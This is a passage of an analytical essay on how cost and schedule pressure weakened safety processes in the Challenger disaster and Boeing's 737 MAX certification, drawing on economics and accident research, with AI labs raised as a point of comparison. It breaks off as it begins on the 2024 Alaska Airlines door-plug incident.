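# How revenue and cost pressure eroded safety in aviation, pharmaceuticals and energy, and what could recur at AI labs

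## How financial pressure can reach a safety decision

Airliners, refineries, drilling rigs and medicines can all kill people when something goes wrong, so the companies behind them have safety processes (tests, reviews, inspections, warnings and rights to stop work) to catch hazards before they do harm. These processes take time and money. Financial pressure is any pressure from revenue, costs, debt, investors or competitors that leaves the person deciding worse off for delaying work or spending money on safety. Schedule pressure is financial pressure in the form of a deadline, which leads someone to shorten or skip a safety process to save time.

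Investigators, courts and reporters have examined what part financial pressure played in some of the worst industrial failures of the past thirty years, including the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the explosions at BP's Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and the selling of the painkiller OxyContin. People now ask the same question about AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. *Reflections on safety*, a post on the OECD's AI site by a former spacecraft test engineer, compares the race to train the next model with NASA's hurry before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Whether the comparison holds depends on how budget pressure comes to affect a decision about a particular test.

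Financial pressure can affect safety decisions partly because the costs of a safety process are easier to see than its benefits. A company knows right away what an inspection costs and how long it will delay work, but nobody can point to an accident that didn't happen. A manager who cancels the inspection can show the saving in this quarter's accounts, which don't record the added risk.

### A bet with invented numbers

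Suppose that skipping a test saves $2 million and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so a firm that would pay for all of the harm would lose more on average than it saved.

The decision might instead fall to a manager who earns a bonus of 1% of any savings against the budget, and who would lose a job worth $3 million in future pay if the accident happened. Or the firm's liability may be limited to $1 billion, because it has no more assets than that or because a statute caps the damages.

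| Who decides | Gain from skipping the test | Expected loss to the decider | Average result for the decider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm that pays for all the harm | $2 million | $10 million | loses $8 million |
| Manager with a budget bonus | $20,000 | $3,000 | gains $17,000 |
| Firm whose liability stops at $1 billion | $2 million | $1 million | gains $1 million |

The hazard is the same in every row. The capped firm comes out ahead because other people bear $9 billion of the possible loss, or $9 million on average. With these numbers, the firm would gain from the bet until the cap reached $2 billion.

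Firms will not quickly learn from experience that this is a mistake, either. A firm that skips such a test on 100 separate projects saves $200 million and has about a 90% chance that none of them will lead to an accident.

### Pay and measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a theory behind the manager's row. In its model, an employer gives a worker several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal.

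In the relevant version of the model, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided among tasks. The worker therefore spends time on whichever task has the higher pay rate, and raising the rate for one task shifts work to it from the others.

Paying for the other tasks as well is difficult because their results are hard to measure. Pay that depends on a noisy signal exposes the worker to risk, and the employer has to compensate the worker for it. With a single signal, the cost of that risk is ½·*r*·*α*²·*σ*², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *α* the pay rate and *σ*² the variance of the measurement error. When the error is large, the employer can afford only a low rate on that task. The employer must then keep the rate low on the easily measured task too, or the worker will neglect the other one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can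 be a flat wage, even where good measures of output exist.

Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In a factory version, workers on piece rates wear out the machines. For a plant manager in the same position, the measured task is cost or output, which the accounts record to the dollar, and the neglected task is preventing an explosion.

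Companies usually try to measure safety with a proxy, a number that managers track because safety itself is hard to measure. Safety includes both personal safety, which means preventing individual injuries such as falls, and process safety, which means preventing rare large accidents such as explosions. Falls happen often enough for a site to count them every month, but explosions do not, so the injury rate easily becomes the proxy for both. A manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate then has a financial reason to fix handrails but not to replace a corroding pipe, and the rate can improve for years while the pipe gets thinner.

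Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure ones to another with weaker incentives. For a dangerous plant, that suggests a safety staff with flat pay and no production target, though this only helps if the people making decisions listen to them.

### Losses that fall on other people

The capped firm's row comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem*, in which the law professor Steven Shavell (1986) asked what happens when someone can cause more harm than they can pay for. If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the size of the loss, then the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*L*. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected loss.

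A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose at most *y*. If it cares only about its average result, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*y* instead, so it spends less on care. In the invented example, *y* is a tenth of *L*, so the firm treats each dollar of harm as ten cents. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

Shavell also found a distortion in which activities firms choose to undertake. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety once the plant is running, and it may also build the plant when it should not.

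Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes an accident, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Because due care removes the liability entirely under a negligence rule, a firm will take it even when its assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm. This result depends on courts being able to tell what due care was, which Shavell's model assumes they can.

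An insurer could pay the $10 billion, but a firm that cannot pay it has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering losses they could never have paid themselves. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the firm is, and weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. Such requirements can also shut out firms that have few assets but do worthwhile work.

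None of this explains much about a rich company that could pay for an accident. A firm with $100 billion in assets and no legal cap on its liability would have to pay the full $10 billion loss. If it still skips the test, there must be another reason, perhaps in the manager's row of the table.

### When the regulator fails to stop it

Governments rely on regulators as well as lawsuits. A regulator can order the company to run the test whatever the company's incentives are. This protection fails under regulatory capture, when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees.

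Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that an industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Many people pay for these favours, but each loses too little to bother finding out about them. The industry has a lot at stake and can offer politicians votes and money, so it tends to win.

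Stigler's evidence included American trucking in the 1930s, when railroads wanted limits on the trucks that were taking their freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese say they think Stigler overclaimed, and they point out that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His statistics covered only trucking and occupational licensing. States with longer rail hauls did allow heavier trucks, as he predicted, but that may be because fewer people lived near the roads there, making heavy trucks less dangerous. Industries have also often fought new regulation and lost.

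Stigler wrote about prices and market entry, not safety, but his logic partly carries over. A strict inspection puts a large cost on one manufacturer and spreads a small benefit over millions of passengers. But a captured safety regulator is not necessarily lax, because incumbents may favor tough rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that big established firms can bear the expense of proving a drug safe more easily than small innovators can.

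A regulator can also rely on the company without having been captured by it, because it lacks the staff or technical knowledge to check everything itself. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees check compliance on its behalf. Those employees know the product far better than an outsider would, but the company pays them and wants the certificate soon, so financial pressure on the company can become pressure on the employees doing the checking.

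### Drift toward a boundary nobody can see

Everyone in the invented example knows that the odds are 1 in 1,000, but nobody in a real plant knows the odds. Much of the research on accidents is about what happens when people don't know them.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the engineer Jens Rasmussen mapped the possible ways of doing a job within three boundaries: economic failure, unbearable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from the economic boundary by asking for efficiency, and workers push it away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to do things. People keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas, and those that save money or effort tend to stick. Work therefore migrates toward the safety boundary, because no steady pressure pushes it back.

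Dangerous systems have several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a disaster. These layers also hide how close people are to an accident, so they don't pull back as they would if they could see the danger. When one crew breaches one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others hold. How safe the crew really is then depends on what other departments have done to the other layers, which the crew cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added by a shipyard, excess passengers, overloaded trucks and time pressure in operations all contributed to the accident, and the people responsible were each trying to run their own part economically.

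This makes the drift hard to prevent. If engineers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. A safety campaign counters the drift only while the campaign lasts. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

Rasmussen's model is a qualitative diagram, and people can fit it to almost any accident afterwards. He lists Chernobyl among the disasters that came from cost pressure in a competitive environment, although that description poorly fits a power station run by the Soviet state. The model is useful for showing how a safety process can decay without anyone deciding to weaken it.

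The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced that kind of decay through NASA's files. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber-like O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at the contractor that built the boosters had objected to launching in the cold. NASA, though a government agency, was under pressure to behave like a company. In *Pressures on the System*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained it.

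The space shuttle's O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how, launch after launch, engineers found damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting the next damage. Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule or standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

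In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman showed how reasonable each step could sound. On one flight, an O-ring had eroded by a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode at all. Likewise, he wrote, a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

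Feynman found the same weakening of standards in the main engines. The original rule required sample parts to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Then cracks were found in turbine blades after 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, and that became the limit for the blades. Officials eventually argued that a crack counted as a failure only if the blade broke.

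By then, Feynman reported, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, according to *Reflections on safety*.

The problem got through reviews that should have caught it. Vaughan found that day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Outside safety inspectors rarely visited, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers had called it serious. According to the Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the day before the launch.

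### Deliberate trade or gradual drift

Observers disagree about whether the Challenger disaster resulted from a deliberate trade, in which people accepted a known hazard to save money or time, or from gradual drift, in which they came to believe the hazard was small. Vaughan read the Commission's report as describing a trade, with managers knowingly taking a chance to keep the schedule. At first she agreed, but she later concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

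Much of Vaughan's case rests on what words meant inside NASA. The Commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters. She found that a waiver was a signed document recording an extra review, so the manager had followed the rules. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in the risk documents for parts throughout the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier assessments that found the O-rings safe enough to fly.

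Vaughan's account also has a weakness. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had seen the danger that night and said so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the culture blinded everyone to it. Feynman's criticism holds even if all the paperwork was in order, since people can follow a procedure perfectly and still treat luck as evidence. The Commission was more careful about schedule pressure than Vaughan's summary of its findings suggests. It wrote that customer commitments "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns", which is closer to drift than to a knowing gamble.

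The two failures need different remedies. In the example of the $2 million test, a firm might expect to pay for all the harm but believe, as NASA's managers did about the shuttle, that the odds of an accident are 1 in 100,000. It would then estimate its expected loss at $100,000 and conclude that skipping the test saves $1.9 million. Doubling the penalty for an accident would raise that estimate only to $200,000, so the firm would still skip the test. The penalty would have to reach $200 billion before the firm ran the test. For a firm that knows the true odds but has capped liability, raising the cap above $2 billion is enough.

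Financial pressure can also contribute to drift by steering attention toward problems that cost money. A NASA manager responsible for the boosters told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on parachute problems than on the O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas the eroding O-rings, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences".

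## The Boeing 737 MAX: designing and certifying an aircraft against a deadline

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157. Airlines had been flying the model for less than two years. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor.

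The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the causes of the crashes and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) called it the most scathing account so far. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and they argue a case against Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But much of their evidence consists of Boeing's own emails, slides and test records, drawn from about 600,000 pages they collected. Their evidence on the business decisions of 2011 is weaker because it comes mostly from press reports.

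### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010, Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's head of commercial aircraft, James Albaugh, played down the threat. He told employees in January 2011 that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on the 737 because it was hard to make a business case for it. He preferred to build an entirely new small aircraft, perhaps towards the end of the decade.

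That spring, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, according to a New York Times story that the House committee cites. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing went ahead with them. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 in August, with commitments from five airlines to buy 496 of them.

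An outside analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new design. Choosing the update was not reckless, and Airbus had done the same. But the 737 dated from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs and crews loaded bags by hand, so it sat close to the ground. The engines on the previous version, the 737 NG, cleared the runway by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. To fit larger engines, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled.

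Updating an old aircraft also changed what Boeing had to prove to the FAA. The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and a manufacturer can ask it to amend an old certificate instead of issuing a new one. The changed parts must then meet current rules, but the manufacturer can request exceptions, for example when complying would be impractical. Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the 737 NG and the MAX.

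One of the exceptions Boeing obtained covered the system that alerts the crew to faults. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a display that ranks faults, so pilots facing several alarms know which to deal with first. The 737 had no such display. In a June 2012 presentation that the House committee obtained, a Boeing employee acknowledged that the 737's alerts didn't meet the current rule. Complying would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and more pilot training. Boeing therefore planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the employee wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story".

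The FAA accepted the argument, and its rules do allow it to consider cost. But Boeing, which stood to save the money, also estimated the cost of compliance. Some experts believe the display might have reduced the confusion in the two cockpits.

### A promise about pilot training

Airlines that already flew the 737 NG wanted their pilots to move to the MAX with as little retraining as possible. The FAA sorts this training into five levels, A to E. At Level A pilots only read printed material, and at Level B they take a computer course but don't need a simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the programme.

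In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, promising to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing was making $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a simulator requirement would have cut its profit on each Southwest aircraft by about 7 or 8%.

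Boeing made the same promise to the market in a July 2014 press release, which said 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course. FAA officials were still challenging that assumption, and the agency did not rule on the question until two years later. In February 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned managers that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, who would not have enough simulators. Because Boeing had sold the aircraft on this basis, it stood to lose more if it later found that pilots needed the training.

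The training target also affected the aircraft's equipment. In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed giving the MAX synthetic airspeed, a system already on Boeing's 787 that calculates the aircraft's speed independently so the crew can check the measured speed against it. The House committee found that managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it could have led the FAA to require simulator training. Nobody can know whether the system would have prevented either crash, but the decision shows how a training target could count against a safety feature, since a new feature that helps pilots might also require them to be trained on it.

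### How MCAS worked

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Because of where the MAX's engines sat, adding thrust at a high angle of attack tended to raise the nose further. Pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back on it during a wind-up turn, a steep test manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification. The rules call for a smooth change in force.

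Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

MCAS was originally meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 Boeing gave it more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. The MAX needed this to meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved the change, but Boeing did not repeat its analyses of what would happen if MCAS failed.

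The MAX had an angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on readings from only one. The House committee blames this choice on faulty assumptions rather than a decision to save money on the second input. Boeing expected pilots to counter any malfunction, and it did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a label that would have brought more FAA scrutiny. In December 2015, a Boeing employee asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but the design did not change.

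Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not respond to MCAS as quickly as assumed. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to such a condition within four seconds. Boeing engineers included the finding in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. Congressional investigators found no evidence that anyone shared the finding with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

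Because only one sensor fed MCAS, Boeing needed practically every crew to react in time, including crews who had never heard of the system. A professional test pilot in a simulator had failed to do so. That single response cannot show how long pilots usually take, but it does show that even a professional could react too slowly.

A second warning came from a test flight in June 2016, when MCAS repeatedly counteracted a pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft, or set the stabiliser for steady flight. One Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes. Another employee raised the danger of false sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted it. Boeing made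 minor adjustments and recorded that the system broke no real requirement.

Boeing's requirements stated that MCAS must "not interfere with dive recovery". Teal told the House committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on his engineers, though none formally reported to him. This fits Rasmussen's account of defences that hide one another's weaknesses well. People who trusted the pilots as a backup saw less need for a second sensor, while few people with authority knew how badly that backup had performed.

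### What the FAA and pilots heard

Boeing staff recognised early on that MCAS could endanger Level B. At a meeting in June 2013, they decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, which the 737 already had. They explained in the minutes that presenting MCAS as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

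Boeing disputed this reading in September 2020, when its lawyer wrote to the House committee that the participants had merely agreed to keep calling the system MCAS. The lawyer left out the part of the record about describing the system differently outside the company, which undermines the defence.

On 30 March 2016, hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, so the timing alone does not prove that Boeing planned to hide the change.

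In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. Boeing had expected up to 16. The next month Boeing gave the technical pilots an award for helping to develop the training. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote of a simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". Later that year he persuaded one foreign airline not to train its pilots in a simulator, and in December he told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$".

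Boeing also failed to disclose a broken alert. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found the fault in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It kept delivering the aircraft without telling the airlines or the FAA, and had delivered about 200 without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the design the agency had approved.

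The 2013 minutes show people choosing their words to avoid cost and training, but they don't show that those people thought MCAS was dangerous and accepted the danger for money. Someone who sincerely believed the system was harmless would have seen simulator training as a waste, and the engineer who answered the question in 2016 seems to have believed roughly that. But the training target gave Boeing a reason to keep information about MCAS from the people most likely to correct that belief. The FAA's training specialists did not know the new MCAS existed, so they could not argue about it as NASA's managers had argued about the O-rings in formal reviews.

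### Testing hours and a countdown clock

Other evidence points more generally to pressure on costs and schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, in which engineers check that changes to the electronics haven't broken anything that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from the engineering flight-deck simulator. The House committee doesn't give the total hours, so we can't tell what proportion these cuts represented. The additional hours would not necessarily have exposed the fault in MCAS, since Boeing staff had already noticed several parts of it.

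Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up in the factory and its first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" and said it reminded staff of the schedule. He also said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Plenty of well-run projects have clocks and bonuses, but in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Boeing was rewarding the part of Teal's job that it could measure to the day.

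Factory staff also saw the pressure. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, near Seattle, emailed the 737's general manager in June 2018 about schedule pressure and its effects on quality and safety. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off", he wrote, adding that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the military would halt production over problems like these, and he recalled the manager replying, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to raise production, and the Lion Air aircraft crashed three months after the meeting.

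Pierson's emails are good evidence that managers heard a safety warning and kept up the pace of production. They are weak evidence about what caused the two crashes, because he was warning about how Boeing assembled the aircraft, and the House committee traces the crashes mainly to how Boeing had designed MCAS.

### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA, like aviation regulators in other countries, delegates certification work, and has done so for more than 50 years. Until the 2000s, it appointed individual company employees or independent consultants, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which took full effect in 2009. Under this programme the FAA authorises a whole company, and an experienced company like Boeing chooses and manages the employees who do the checking.

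Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorized representatives. They were supposed to represent the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between most of them and the agency's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both the old and new arrangements told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, and that the new one had lost this check.

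The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, according to an international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX after the crashes. There was roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

Under the programme, the company was supposed to handle routine, well-understood items while the FAA kept the risky and novel ones. For the MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, including the system safety documents for MCAS. Since Boeing had presented MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim, the FAA had little reason to see it as novel.

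The House committee identified four matters on which representatives kept the FAA in the dark:

- the 2013 decision on how to describe MCAS
- the 10-second response in the simulator, which at least four representatives knew about
- the worries about repeated activation after the 2016 test flight
- the broken sensor alert

The representative in the test flight case did raise the problem inside Boeing, but colleagues explained it away and it went no further. The FAA had delegated to the representatives the job of confirming that the aircraft met its rules, but no rule required them to report such concerns to the agency. The committee concedes that not all of these cases broke FAA regulations.

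Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, late in the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The survey gathered opinions and does not identify a bad decision on the MAX. But Boeing relied on these representatives to speak up, so it should have been concerned that 29% of respondents worried about doing so.

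The FAA's test pilots in Seattle knew that MCAS had been made more powerful, because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the FAA specialists deciding on pilot training or the FAA office overseeing Boeing. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their technical staff in Boeing's favour, including over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Managers are entitled to do this, and such formal disagreements were fairly rare.

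In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, unions representing FAA staff had warned that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake will always judge its own compliance correctly. They also objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

The House committee calls the result regulatory capture. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, which supports the charge. However, only a quarter of the wider safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Much of what went wrong with MCAS can also be explained without regulatory capture, because even an FAA engineer who was entirely loyal to the public could not have questioned a redesign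 that nobody had mentioned.

The FAA's penalties were also small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 enforcement investigations, some of them into its failure to fix known problems, and faced another $24 million in penalties if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion.

### The two crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the replacement gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was happening. He had the crew flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's trim control, and they landed safely. The captain later logged several warnings but did not mention the switches.

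The crew who took over in the morning therefore didn't know about them. The sensor failed in the same way. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while several alarms were going off, and the pilots repeatedly countered it until they lost control. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft had no known technical problems before its flight, but its left sensor began giving false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times.

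Indonesia's accident investigators found fault with Lion Air as well as with the design. They rejected the mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because the photographs showed a different aircraft. They also found that the previous flight's captain had left his log entry incomplete, which deprived the last crew of information that could have saved them. Critics of the airlines have also questioned the pilots' experience. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, and Lion Air had a reputation for promoting inexperienced pilots quickly. But the House committee notes that both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500.

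These faults help explain why the first aircraft crashed that morning, but they do much less to explain why a second aircraft, with a different maintenance history and crew, crashed the same way within five months. The flight to Jakarta is the best evidence for Boeing's belief that pilots could handle a malfunction, but even on that flight, a third person with no flying duties found the solution.

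### The FAA's forecast of 15 more crashes

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each sent pilots instructions for dealing with a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Neither set of instructions named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if MCAS wasn't fixed, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. FAA officials said repeatedly between the crashes that they lacked the data to justify grounding it.

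The estimate covered decades of flying, so it was a less obvious reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds. Fifteen crashes over 30 years would average one every two years, with fewer in the early years, when fewer aircraft were flying. Someone looking at those numbers might have thought that a fix within a few months would come in time. The second crash came three months after the estimate, which could have been bad luck but also suggests that the FAA had underestimated the risk. By letting the aircraft keep flying, the FAA still gambled with other people's lives, on odds it knew were poor for a new airliner. Its head of aviation safety told the House committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

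Boeing meanwhile continued to argue for light training. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS through Level A training, which meant reading printed material. On 1 March the FAA warned that the changes might not qualify for Level A. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed nine days later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

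### An aircraft that met the rules

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. FAA staff reached the same conclusion in a draft review of MCAS dated February 2019, though they questioned some of the assumptions behind it. The House committee largely accepts this, but argues that the rules are inadequate if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months. The sensor alert is an exception to that compliance, because the aircraft Boeing delivered did not match the approved design.

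Experts disagreed about whether requiring a new type certificate would have helped. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of people in aviation, who all said it would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate let Boeing leave out modern safety features such as the crew-alerting display. The international panel found that the FAA had followed the process for a changed aircraft, and that the process dealt adequately with separate changes but not with their combined effects. The panel's finding seems the most useful answer, because MCAS looked like a small addition to an old system when examined alone, and the danger came from how it combined with a single sensor and pilots who knew nothing about it.

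The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, around 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest for simulator training. Unlike Shavell's firm, which takes risks because it cannot pay for the harm, Boeing lost far more than it could have saved. This suggests that its managers misjudged the odds or were answering to shorter-term targets. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not activate repeatedly. In January 2020, it also recommended that MAX pilots train in a simulator.

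## Boeing's factories after the crashes, 2019–2026

The cost of the 737 MAX crashes gave Boeing good reason to become more careful, but the criminal penalty added little to that cost. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million.

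The penalty equalled what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only takes back the savings is a weak deterrent, because a company that doesn't get caught keeps the money.

The three years were due to end on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9.

### Four missing bolts

About six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost its left door plug, a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. All 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries.

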